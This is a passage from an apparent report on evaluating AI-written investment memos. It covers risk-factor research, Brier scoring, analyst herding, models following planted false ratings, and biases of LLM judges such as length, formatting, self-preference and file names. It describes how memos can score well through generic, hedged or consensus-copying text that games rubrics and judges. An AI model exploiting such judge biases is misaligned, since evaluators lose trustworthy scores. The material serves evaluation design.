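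This is the best evidence that a risk list can be informative, but it gives little support to Memo A. A company's managers know things that outsiders don't, and they can be sued for leaving out a material risk. If Larkmoor's own lawyers added a page about lost renewals, readers would learn that someone inside the company was worried. A language model working from public documents has no inside knowledge and faces no penalty for adding a risk, so the length of its list is a much weaker signal. This last point is an inference, because Campbell and colleagues studied companies' disclosures, not analysts' reports.

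Specificity seems to matter as well as quantity. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured it as the share of words in the risk-factor section that name a person, place or organization, or state a sum of money, a percentage, a time or a date. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than the same sentence with the segment and supplier unnamed. Memo A's sentence on risks would score zero. Across 14,865 annual filings from 2006 to 2011, about 5% of the words qualified on average. The more specific the section, the more the company's shares moved in either direction over the three days around the filing, after adjusting for the market.

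The effect is small. One standard deviation more specificity added 0.08 percentage points to an average move of 4%. As a placebo test, Hope and colleagues took filings from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and assigned each company the specificity of its 2006 section. The relation disappeared, which makes it less likely that companies with specific sections are simply those whose shares move more. When they split the measure into parts, sums of money and dates mattered most, while names of people, places and organizations had no statistically significant effect.

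Hope and colleagues also looked at analysts at Morgan Stanley, who since 2007 have had to give a price for a bull case and a bear case as well as their central valuation. If these analysts judge risk well, their central valuation should miss by more when the range between the two cases is wider. Among 627 company-years, the study found this pattern only where the company's risk section was in the most specific fifth, and not where it was in the least specific fifth. Memo A's bull and bear cases have no prices, so no outcome could show that their range was too narrow or too wide.

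Grading memos by counting names and numbers, though, would also reward irrelevant details. "Larkmoor opened its Denver office on March 3, 2009" would raise the count but contains no information about risk, and a language model can produce any number of such sentences. Hope and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between their measure and accounting students' ratings. That is decent for text whose writers were not trying to raise the count, but training a model on the count would reward it for doing so.

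### More text, and the part that changes

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that 10-K filings became longer, more repetitive, less specific and fuller of boilerplate between 1996 and 2013. When the text was sorted into 150 topics, three accounted for virtually all of the added length, and one of those was risk factors. New accounting and disclosure rules explained most of the increase. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a high-level study. Hope and colleagues, however, report a similar pattern in the risk section itself, where the number of specific words rose from year to year but total words rose faster.

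Requiring companies to discuss risks may also make their texts more alike. Before the SEC required a risk section, companies could choose to list risks to protect their forecasts from lawsuits. *Carrot or Stick* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) found that companies in more danger of being sued listed more risks, updated the wording more and wrote more readably. These differences shrank once the section became mandatory. That convergence alone doesn't show whether the careless companies improved or the careful ones stopped trying, but either way the text became less useful for telling companies apart.

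When most of a section repeats last year's, the changes are the natural place to look for new information. *Lazy Prices*, by the economists Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, builds on this idea. According to ThinkAdvisor's summary of their research, *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018), the typical 10-K grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017, while the share of text that changed from year to year shrank. Changes in wording had little immediate effect on the share price but strongly predicted its later movements, which suggests that investors missed information in the filings.

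Studies of the risk section reach similar findings, except on timing. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found lower returns around the filing date for companies that updated their risk factors between annual reports, so investors noticed at least some of these changes immediately. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* found that larger changes in individual risk factors were associated with a lower variance risk premium, which is roughly the extra that investors pay for protection against volatile prices. The researchers think the changes reduced uncertainty about the company's risk. Investors may notice quarterly updates more easily because companies with nothing new to report can leave them out.

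A memo can similarly be tested by comparing the writer's risk list with last quarter's. Memo A's writer could reuse all seven risks every quarter.

### Why companies keep writing them

Companies may keep writing generic risk sections, even if specific ones serve investors better, because official readers such as judges reward them. A 1995 law gives US companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that go wrong, provided that "meaningful" warnings accompanied the forecasts. Congress said that boilerplate would not be enough. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018) examines how federal judges applied this standard in more than 500 court opinions from 1996 to 2015. In over 80% of them, the judge ruled on whether the warnings were good enough.

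Judges were less likely to find fault with longer and less specific warnings. In a case against Motorola, one judge noted in the company's favor that its risk factors ran "beyond eight pages". When judges found warnings inadequate, they most often said the company had omitted a material risk. SEC staff, who review filings and write to companies about defects, were less likely to object to risk sections with standard industry wording.

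Long, general text is the safest with these graders, as it is with a rubric that checks whether items are present, even though the graders were trained professionals whose guidance told them to reject boilerplate. The evidence is correlational, and the court sample contains only companies that were sued. But the results held after the researchers controlled for the company's risk, its industry, the court circuit and the topics in the risk section.

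The SEC revised its risk-factor disclosure rule in 2020. Companies that include generic risks must now put them at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors", and a risk section longer than 15 pages needs a summary of no more than two pages. This probably helps readers find the specific risks. But companies still don't have to state how likely or how large each risk is, and they can include as many generic risks as before. A benchmark developer could copy this by asking models to separate generic risks from specific ones, though a judge would still have to check that the specific ones matter.

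### Scoring a stated probability

A hedge is easier to assess when the writer states a probability. The usual measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who puts 70% on a revenue miss scores 0.09 if the miss happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

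To see where a score comes from, put all forecasts with the same stated probability into one group. Group *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* forecasts at probability *p<sub>k</sub>*, and the event happened in a share *ȳ<sub>k</sub>* of them. Over all *N* forecasts, it happened in a share *ȳ*, the base rate. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar{y}_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

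Reliability is the penalty for stating probabilities that don't match what happens, and a forecaster with no such penalty is calibrated. Resolution is the credit for separating cases where the event is more likely from cases where it is less likely. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so the forecaster can't affect it except by choosing different ones. Here are four forecasters who face events with a base rate of 50%:

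| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 70% or 30% equally often, right 70% of the time | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Says 90% or 10% equally often, right 70% of the time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Says 100% or 0% equally often, right 70% of the time | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

Calibration alone is a poor test of a memo, because a writer can be perfectly calibrated but useless by quoting the base rate every time, such as 50% for events that happen half the time. Resolution distinguishes these forecasts from informative ones. For a reader who knows only the base rate, resolution is the added information defined earlier, applied to a yes-or-no outcome.

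The last two rows show why a sensible writer hedges. These forecasters know as much as the one who says 70% or 30%, but they lose everything they gained from that knowledge, or more, by overstating it. Only a reader who knew their records could correct for this and recover the full 0.04.

Memo B has this fault. Its writer says revenue "will be" $460m, though her record supports a best forecast of $480m with a typical error of about $35m. If her errors follow a bell curve, revenue has about a 72% chance of falling below the $500m consensus. If she were calibrated, she would write something like "revenue is about 70% likely to miss consensus", which would put her in the second row of the table.

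Probabilities like this can also be tested much faster than stock picks. If half of all companies miss consensus and a writer calls 70% of cases correctly, her success rate is two standard errors above chance after 25 independent forecasts. The analyst who beat the market by 3 points a year needed 400 picks to reach that level. The 70% is hypothetical and would be impressive in practice, and at 55% she would need 400 forecasts too.

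A writer can still game the raw score by choosing easy events. If 95% of companies like Larkmoor keep their finance chief for the year, a writer who always forecasts 95% scores 0.0475, far better than 0.21, with no resolution. Wide ranges have the same problem. Consensus on Larkmoor has a typical error of $40m, so a forecast of "$420m to $580m" will be right about 95% of the time but gives readers only the consensus and its usual error. Any comparison of Brier scores has to use the same events for every writer, or at least subtract the score of a base-rate forecast.

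Memo A can't be scored this way because it gives no probabilities. "Near-term volatility remains possible" is true whether the shares double, halve or stay flat, and a squared error can't be calculated from the word "possible". The same goes for "could", "may" and "cannot be excluded". A writer who forecasts 50% every time at least gets a score of 0.25, and anyone who compares that with the base rate can see that the forecasts were uninformative.

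### When vague wording carries information

A vague phrase can inform a reader, and so deserve credit without a number, if the writer uses it more often before one outcome than before the other. Suppose an analyst writes that "renewals feel soft" in 60% of her reports that precede a revenue miss and in 30% of those that don't. A reader who thought a miss had a 50% chance should raise that to 67% on seeing the phrase. If another analyst writes it in 90% of both kinds of report, the reader should stay at 50%, and the phrase is filler.

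*Vague Knowledge* (Xiao and Zang, 2025) proposes that an imprecise signal is informative if it rules out at least one outcome and uninformative if it rules out none. People often use words to convey knowledge about future payoffs that they can't, or would rather not, express as a number. In 209,723 analyst reports, the tone of the text predicted the errors in the analysts' own numerical forecasts, and the relation was stronger in reports with vaguer language. The analysts therefore seem to have conveyed information in their text that they left out of their forecasts.

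The tone of a report also predicted how the same analyst would later revise the earnings forecast, the recommendation and the target price (the level the analyst expects the shares to reach). In a much larger sample of over 1.1 million reports, Ke (2024), in *Analysts’ Belief Formation in Their Own Words*, found that text predicts forecast errors and revisions. Both results could also arise if analysts are slow to update their numbers when their opinions change. In either case, the text gives readers information that the numbers don't.

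In a follow-up study, *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured the effect for target prices using 41,640 reports from one brokerage. They hid the company's name and the target price, then had a language model score each report from −3 to +3 on ten questions, such as whether industry conditions would improve. They aimed to predict whether the analysts' next target price would be higher, lower or unchanged. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen report that preceded a change above one that did not, where 0.5 is guessing.

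| Predictors of the next target price | Raised or unchanged | Cut or unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Latest change in target price and industry sector | 0.621 | 0.579 |
| The same, plus the ten scores | 0.640 | 0.612 |
| The same, plus a detailed numerical encoding of the text instead | 0.658 | 0.630 |

The gain is real but modest, and somewhat larger for cuts. Negative views on industry conditions and upcoming events tended to precede cuts, which suggests that some analysts mention a problem in the text before they adjust their numbers for it. Kim and Lim didn't test whether the scores predict earnings or returns, so the text might predict what the analyst does next and still be wrong about the company.

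Kim and Lim's language model scored a report zero on a question when the report's view was balanced, and left the score blank when the report didn't cover the question. For the predictions, Kim and Lim replaced the blanks with zeros, which worked about as well as keeping track of which questions a report had skipped. Knowing whether an analyst had offered a balanced view or no view at all evidently helped these predictions very little.

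These analysts talk to managers, customers and investors, and may have impressions that they can't easily quantify. A language model's vague wording may or may not reflect anything similar. A grader could test this in the same way, by checking whether the model's tone predicts the errors in its own forecasts. Until someone does, "renewals feel soft" deserves less trust in a machine-written memo than in a report by an analyst who has followed Larkmoor for ten years.

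### How LLM judges react to expressions of doubt

A good judge would mark down Memo A's hedges and leave "about 70% likely" alone. The available evidence suggests that judges react to the wording instead. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests how LLM judges respond to epistemic markers (words that show how sure the writer is), both when grading single answers and when choosing between two. Every judge tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, penalized answers with these markers, so their judgments did not depend only on whether the content was correct. They penalized markers of doubt more than markers of confidence.

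GPT-4o is now an old model, and current judges may behave differently. The study also didn't cover investment memos, where readers expect some hedging and a missing caveat can look careless. The direction of the bias still matters, because a judge asked for an overall impression may penalize Memo A for the same hedge that earns it points on the rubric, and neither the penalty nor the points depend on whether the doubt is justified.

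The conflict can arise within a single criterion. Suppose a rubric requires a forecast that revenue will fall short of consensus. "Revenue is about 70% likely to miss consensus" should meet it, and "revenue could miss consensus" should not, because it commits the writer to nothing. A lenient judge gives the point to both, so the second writer gets credit for a forecast she never made. A judge that penalizes doubt may give it to neither. The first writer can then earn the point by replacing "is about 70% likely to" with "will", which worsens her Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 in the table above.

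Asking what would count against a sentence is a better way to separate honest doubt from evasion than looking for particular words:

| Sentence | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| "Revenue could miss consensus if spending slows." | Nothing |
| "Renewals feel softer than last year." | A record of writing this equally often before good and bad years |
| "Revenue is about 70% likely to miss consensus." | A set of such forecasts that come true much more or less than 70% of the time |
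| "Revenue will be $460m." | Next year's accounts |

If the evidence on Larkmoor is balanced, 50% is the right answer, and a writer who honestly says so should not score lower than one who invents a view. But she has given no reason to change the forecast, so she should earn no points for investment judgment. Her 50% becomes useful if she says 80% about other companies and is right about as often as she claims, because readers then know which companies she has a view on.

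## Restating the consensus view

Memo A's revenue forecast of $500m can be wrong, unlike the risks and hedges in the memo. But other analysts also expect $500m, so readers learn nothing from the forecast even if it is exactly right.

Copying consensus is still a safe way to score well. An expert writing a rubric for Larkmoor has to decide what forecast is reasonable long before the result is known. She will read the company's filings and published analyst research. A language model with a search tool reads much the same material, so both will probably end up near $500m. Memo B's $460m looks like a mistake unless the expert has also seen the procurement records. Nobody lowers Memo A's score if consensus later proves wrong.

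The LLM judge may make this worse. Models are trained on published text, which usually describes software companies with recurring revenue as keeping their customers, so a judge may rate Memo A as sound simply because it is familiar. This is a conjecture, and the closest evidence comes from models that rate stocks rather than grade memos.

### Models that follow the analyst's rating

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports, each of which opens by rating a stock bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked language models to read each report as an investor and give their own rating. The models saw three versions of each report: the original, one without the opening sentence, and one with a false rating in that sentence. Here are the results for six of the models:

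| Model | Agrees with analyst, rating removed | Agrees with analyst, rating shown | Follows a false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.4% | 98.3% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 57.3% | 78.0% | 55.9% |

High agreement is not surprising even when the model isn't shown the rating, because analysts still argue for it in the rest of the report. Analysts also rated 72% of the stocks bullish and only 26 bearish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with them 72% of the time. Showing the rating raised agreement by 6 to 21 points, depending on the model.

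The false ratings are better evidence that models follow the rating itself. With the rating removed, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports, so it could have matched a false rating by coincidence on at most about that share. It matched the false rating on 33.5% of reports, which suggests that one false sentence in a report of about 4,000 tokens changed its answer at least a fifth of the time. Newer models may be harder to sway, but among the models tested, larger ones weren't reliably harder to sway than smaller ones.

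Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with the shares' later returns, using cutoffs that classed about 30% of stocks as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and so was GPT-5 when it could see their ratings. Random guessing among three labels would do about as well. The same GPT-5 answers would score 95% against an answer key written by the analysts.

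To make the models more independent, Hu and Zhao deleted every sentence that contained a strongly opinionated word. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 36%, and the best model reached 38%. Hu and Zhao interpret this as better reasoning, but rating every stock neutral would have scored 40%, so the models may only have become less inclined to say "bullish".

Their other remedy was to train small open models to prefer independent reasoning over reasoning that followed the analyst. To produce the independent examples, they told a language model how the shares had performed and asked it to reason its way to that result. They report less herding and better accuracy after training. But such examples seem as likely to teach a model to justify a conclusion it already has as to reach a good one.

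### Measuring departures from consensus

Whether a writer's forecasts add anything to consensus is a question for a regression. For company *i*, let *c<sub>i</sub>* be consensus, *F<sub>i</sub>* the memo's forecast and *Y<sub>i</sub>* the outcome. The surprise is *Y<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*, and the memo's departure is *F<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*. The regression is

$$Y_i - c_i = \alpha + \beta\,(F_i - c_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

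If β is 1, readers should take the writer's departures from consensus at face value. If it is 0.5, they should move their forecast half as far from consensus as she does, and if it is 0, they should ignore her departures. The estimate of β is the covariance of surprises and departures divided by the variance of the departures. For a writer like Memo A's, who always repeats consensus, every departure is zero, so the estimate is zero divided by zero. No amount of data can show that her forecasts explain the surprises, because her departures never vary. A writer whose forecasts are always exactly $40m below consensus has the same problem, since α absorbs a constant difference.

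In the earlier example, Memo B's writer had a β of 0.5. Her added information is β² times her average squared departure, or 0.25 × 1,600 = 400, as before.

A single result is very little evidence about either writer's skill. If Larkmoor's revenue is $470m, Memo A misses by $30m and Memo B by $10m. If it is $498m, Memo A misses by $2m and Memo B by $38m. Memo B is closer whenever revenue is below $480m. But $480m is the best forecast for a reader who knows both figures, so if errors are symmetric, each memo has an even chance of being closer. Even over hundreds of companies, counting how often each writer's memo was closer would rate the two writers equal, although only one of them helps readers forecast.

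In this example, twelve independent forecasts would be enough to put β two standard errors above zero, because departures from consensus explain a quarter of the variance in surprises, which is a generous figure. If they explained 1%, it would take about 400 forecasts, and more if the companies all depended on the same economy.

A writer can't earn credit in this regression just by differing from consensus. Suppose she randomly adds $40m to the consensus forecast or subtracts $40m from it. Her β is zero, and a reader who takes her forecasts at face value doubles his expected squared error from 1,600 to 3,200. A reward based on consensus would therefore have to depend on how much a forecast improves on it.

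### Forecasting earnings from company filings

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* shows how models behave when they are given analysts' consensus forecasts. The study tested 13 open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 45,964 quarterly filings by American companies from 2001 to 2024. To predict the next quarter's earnings per share, a model read management's discussion of the quarter, a ranking of the company's financial figures among companies that filed on the same day, and a summary of analysts' forecasts.

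The researchers asked for the prediction in two ways. In the direct version, the model gave its own figure. In the anchored version, it gave an adjustment of up to $3 in either direction from the analysts' average, with instructions to keep the adjustment close to zero unless the filing provided strong evidence. The direct prompt also supplied the average and called it an anchor, so the comparison doesn't show how knowing the consensus affects predictions.

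| | Direct | Anchored |
|---|---|---|
| Average position among the analysts (percentile) | 43.4 | 54.3 |
| Lowest and highest model average | 36.6 to 49.3 | 29.5 to 75.3 |
| Forecasts inside the analysts' range | 41.1% | 59.5% |

Most of the direct forecasts fell outside the analysts' range, with 35.0% lower than every analyst's forecast and 23.9% higher. These two groups roughly cancelled out, so the average direct forecast was just below the middle of the analysts' forecasts. The anchored forecasts were much more likely to look like an analyst's.

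The study reports that they were also less accurate, with the average error against reported earnings rising by 10.798. It gives no unit for this figure, which is hard to take literally as dollars per share. If the models stayed within the $3 limit, consensus must have missed by at least $7.80 per share on average, which is more than most companies earn in a quarter. A few extreme filings or a mismatch of units could explain the figure. The increase has a *t*-statistic of 9.41, but this seems to measure consistency across the 13 models, and the same problem filings would affect all of them.

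Extreme values distort counts of wins much less. Anchoring barely changed how often the models beat the median analyst (up 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance), but they beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often. Part of that drop is built into the measure, because the "best" analyst is whoever turned out to be closest, and a forecast near the middle of a group rarely beats the group's luckiest member. The safest reading is that anchoring made the forecasts look more professional without making them better, and that it reduced accuracy by an uncertain amount.

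The strongest direct models beat the median analyst on 40% to 43% of filings. As with the Larkmoor memos, this doesn't show whether they added information. A model that copied consensus might well do better on this test, because averaging cancels some of the analysts' errors. The study doesn't report how consensus would have scored, or whether the models' departures from it predicted the surprises. The models are also small by current standards.

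In a separate task, the models ranked companies by their expected share-price reaction. Adding analysts' forecasts to the filing barely changed the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings (up or down 0.0003, depending on the day). Adding the financial rankings raised it by 0.009 on the day of the filing and 0.010 on the next. This small gain vanished when the researchers gave one model another company's rankings. Share prices probably already reflect the published forecasts. But the forecasts covered the coming quarter, so the models couldn't use them to tell whether the reported quarter had beaten expectations, where consensus might have helped most.

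### Why human analysts stay close to one another

Economists studied this behavior in people long before language models wrote research. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, modeled managers who care about their reputations and may ignore their own valuable information to copy other managers' investments. Although this is wasteful for society, it can be rational for the manager because able people in the model tend to receive similar signals, so doing what others do looks like a sign of ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on the paper, showed that managers in this model would herd even without that similarity, except in degenerate cases.

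*Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) applied a similar idea to earnings forecasts. Analysts in its model publish figures closer to earlier expectations, and to other analysts' forecasts, than their own information justifies. In the regression above, simple shading like this would give a β greater than 1. An analyst whose information justifies a cut of $20m might publish a cut of $5m. A reader who knew her habit could multiply by four to recover the full cut, but could not do so if she published no cut at all. Some readers seem to adjust for herding. According to Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), a study of recommendations on 5,714 companies by the economists Jegadeesh and Kim concluded that investors are well aware of herding, and that this awareness usually reduces its effect on prices.

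The careers of real analysts fit these models. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, over bold ones. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that boldness increases with an analyst's experience, past accuracy and brokerage size. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found strong herding after analysts changed employer but no significant overall effect on accuracy, so a grader who looked only at accuracy could miss the herding.

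A rubric can put a model in much the same position as a new analyst who is nervous about making a bold forecast. The model's position may even be harsher, because an employer eventually sees whether the analyst's forecast was right, while a rubric score is final before anyone knows the outcome.

### What analysts' reports add to their numbers

Despite these incentives, analysts' text contains information missing from their numbers, as the studies of vague wording found. The text also seems to help predict share prices. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, studied 1.2 million reports on large and medium-sized American companies from 2000 to 2023. Lv used a language model, LLaMA3-8B, to convert each report into 4,096 numbers. He then used a simple regression, fitted only on earlier years, to predict the company's share-price return over the next twelve months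 from those numbers.

Lv then tested this text-based prediction alongside the analyst's latest changes to her recommendation, earnings forecast and target price. This test resembles the consensus regression, except that the outcome is returns and the baseline is the analyst's own numbers. The text still predicted returns, while the three numerical changes had no statistically significant effect.

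The predictions, like Memo B's, needed heavy discounting. For the tenth of reports with the most favorable text, the method predicted an average return of 43%, but the shares returned 17%. For the tenth with the least favorable text, it predicted a loss of 19%, but the shares gained 12%. The difference in returns between the two groups was 5 percentage points, compared with the 62 predicted.

A portfolio that bought the stocks with the most favorable predictions and bet against those with the least favorable earned 1.04% a month. Lv then combined the text predictions with known trading signals, some based on analysts' forecasts and others on company finances and share prices. The information ratio, the average return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that excess return, ranged from 0.73 to 1.41. Adding the text to both sets of signals raised the Sharpe ratio, a similar measure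 of return relative to risk, from 1.02 to 1.60.

Strategic outlook, which includes the investment thesis and the discussion of growth and valuation, made up 15% of sentences but accounted for 41% of the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, the largest share. Financial analysis made up 37% of sentences but accounted for 16% of the ratio, perhaps because investors learn reported figures quickly from other sources. Within the outlook sections, discussion of company fundamentals accounted for 87% of that section's contribution and risks for 13%.

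The text was most useful where it differed from the headline. Many of the reports with the best predictions followed bad news and came with a downgrade, but described good long-term prospects. Lv thinks that analysts and investors overreact to the bad news, while the analyst's written argument still contains her better judgment. Alternatively, the method could have learned that shares tend to recover after bad news, whatever the analyst thinks. But portfolios built on the tone of the reports alone earned no significant excess return, which is evidence against that explanation.

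There is also the risk that LLaMA3 had read about later events. Its training data ran to March 2023, so for most of the test period it could have known which companies went on to do well. Lv repeated the test using only months after each model's training data ended:

| Model | Test period | Average monthly return | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | January 2019 to June 2024 | 1.76% | 2.4 |
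| RoBERTa | March 2019 to June 2024 | 2.01% | 2.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | October 2022 to June 2024 | 1.59% | 1.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | April 2023 to June 2024 | 2.70% | 1.4 |

The last column is calculated from the standard deviation of the returns and the number of months. LLaMA3's return is high, but 15 months are too few to prove much. Most of the evidence against leaked knowledge comes from the two oldest models, which each have more than five years of returns from after their training data ends. Leaked knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, though the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

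Kim and Lim's study of target prices addresses consensus more directly. Analysts who expected earnings to beat consensus tended to raise their target prices later, after controlling for the other views in their reports. Expected earnings growth was not significantly related to later increases. Other investors may also expect the growth, but an analyst who expects a beat disagrees with them by definition.

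Human analysts wrote all of these reports, so the reports are evidence that investment writing can add information, but not that a language model's memo does.

### When agreement is the right answer

Consensus is hard to beat because analysts' individual mistakes partly cancel out. For most companies in most quarters, a writer has no good reason to depart from it, and forcing her to find one would make her forecasts worse. Hu and Zhao's finding that analysts' ratings did no better than guessing doesn't contradict this, because predicting whether a stock will beat others is much harder than predicting next year's revenue.

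Memo A wrongly presents agreement with consensus as insight. It attributes the $500m to "disciplined execution" and digital adoption, as if the writer had derived the figure from them. An honest version, "We have no reason to differ from consensus, which is $500m," would be shorter and just as accurate, but it would lose the points for discussing revenue growth.

Agreement with the consensus can also be informative when it follows a check that could have contradicted it. Suppose Memo B's writer had looked up the same 90 colleges and found that 86 had renewed. She would have forecast $500m, as Memo A does, but her memo would have given a reader worried about renewals good reason to worry less. Her departure from the consensus would be zero for Larkmoor but not for other companies, so the regression could still measure how much her forecasts are worth. Nothing in Memo A suggests that its writer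 checked anything that could have changed the forecast.

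## How LLM judges respond to length, confidence and jargon

A good judge would mark Memo A down because nothing in it suggests that its writer checked anything. Whether an LLM judge does so depends partly on the rubric and partly on how much writing style affects the judge's scores.

### From text to score

A developer gives the judge a prompt with the question, the memo, the criteria and sometimes a model answer, and asks for a score. The judge generates the score the same way it generates any other word. It may write out its reasons first, but the score doesn't have to follow from them. This method usually works well for a criterion like "names competition as a risk". On a scale of 1 to 5, though, the judge also has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and irrelevant details can affect that decision.

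A file name alone can change an LLM judge's score. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the file name, for example to suggest that Claude or someone called Chen had written the document. The typical effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points, but for one document Sonnet's average differed by 0.85 points between two names, which is a large gap given that all 10,944 scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8. Popov didn't test the names of banks, so the study doesn't show whether a famous letterhead would help Memo A.

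Style can influence a grade more when the rubric describes its scores vaguely. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for "thorough" treatment of risk and 3 for "adequate." Neither word makes clear whether seven unranked risks are thorough, so the judge has little to rely on except how thorough memos usually look, and Memo A looks like one.

A judge can also give a memo credit for being on the right topic. Memo A advises investors to monitor customer retention, and Memo B reports that 60 of 90 colleges renewed. Both would match a criterion about retention if the judge only looked for the subject. To tell them apart, the judge has to check what each sentence claims.

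Like its familiar view of the company, Memo A's familiar prose may raise its score. Chang and colleagues warn that judges may reward text that resembles the memos in their training data. This is plausible, but their experiment on investment decisions doesn't isolate this effect.

### Early findings and current judges

In much of the early research, LLM judges chose between two answers to the same question. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reviews these studies. From 2023 onwards, researchers found that judges favored answers in certain positions in the prompt, preferred longer answers more than human raters did, and favored answers they had written themselves. Fake references and rich formatting also swayed them. These findings describe models that developers have since replaced, and results for newer judges are much more mixed.

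*Judging the Judges* tested five models from 2024 and 2025. In the length test, each judge compared 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but meant to be no better. In the formatting test, each judge compared plain prose with the same content formatted with markdown headings, bullet points and bold type. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it chose the other one, so a neutral judge would score 0.

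| Judge | Longer version | Markdown version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude's apparent preference for short answers is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so it may be chance. The formatting effect is larger than the length effect for every judge except Llama, for which the two are about equal. The judges' preference for markdown doesn't seem to reflect a real gain in readability, since two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average on 30 of the pairs, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Memo A's writer could probably gain more from adding headings than from adding another paragraph.

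*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions. The largest value was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because the study used one rubric and a different measure of length bias. The paper also warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared elsewhere.

The newest judges may be biased against long answers rather than towards them. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026 on pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, where one answer was clearer than the other. They padded the clearer answer and checked whether the judge switched to the other one more often than it would if they repeated the question unchanged. All five switched often enough to count as biased against padding. But the answers differed mainly in clarity, and padding can make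 a clear answer less clear, so some of these switches may have been justified.

Neither result settles how a judge would treat Memo A. Padding usually uses more words for the same content, whereas almost every sentence in Memo A introduces a new topic. A judge could penalize repetition and still treat all those topics as thorough coverage.

Self-preference also varies by judge now. In a second experiment, Popov had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write 90 texts, then compared each judge's scores for its own company's texts with the scores he would expect given the judge's general strictness and the writer's general quality. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own company's texts 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 points higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own company's texts 0.28 points lower. The texts were essays and reports on subjects such as chess and inflation,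 not investment memos. A developer who uses one company's model both to write and to grade still can't assume that the bias is zero, or guess its direction.

Cheaper judges may bring back old problems. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and found them 37 times cheaper than the 2026 LLM judges. All eight changed verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which the 2026 LLM judges rarely did. Several also favored an answer when the prompt included a claim that most people preferred it.

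### Long and wrong, or short and right

ValueBlindBench, an April 2026 preprint by Chang and colleagues at the company Blossom AI, comes closer to investment memos. It gave four language models an hour of one-minute cryptocurrency prices, a portfolio's current state and limits on what they could trade. Each model chose trades and wrote a rationale for them. The models made 1,000 decisions across five market periods, 250 each.

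Three judges from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored each rationale from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, such as position sizing and handling of uncertainty. All three had also written some of the rationales.

To test the judges, Chang and colleagues added 100 control memos written to a known specification. Half were long, confident and wrong. The other half were correct and cited at least three features of the data, but contained no hedging and were at most 60 tokens long (here, roughly 60 words).

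| Type of text | Number | Average score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rationales | 1,000 | 4.35 | 4.33–4.61 |
| Long, confident, wrong | 50 | 1.44 | 1.33–1.53 |
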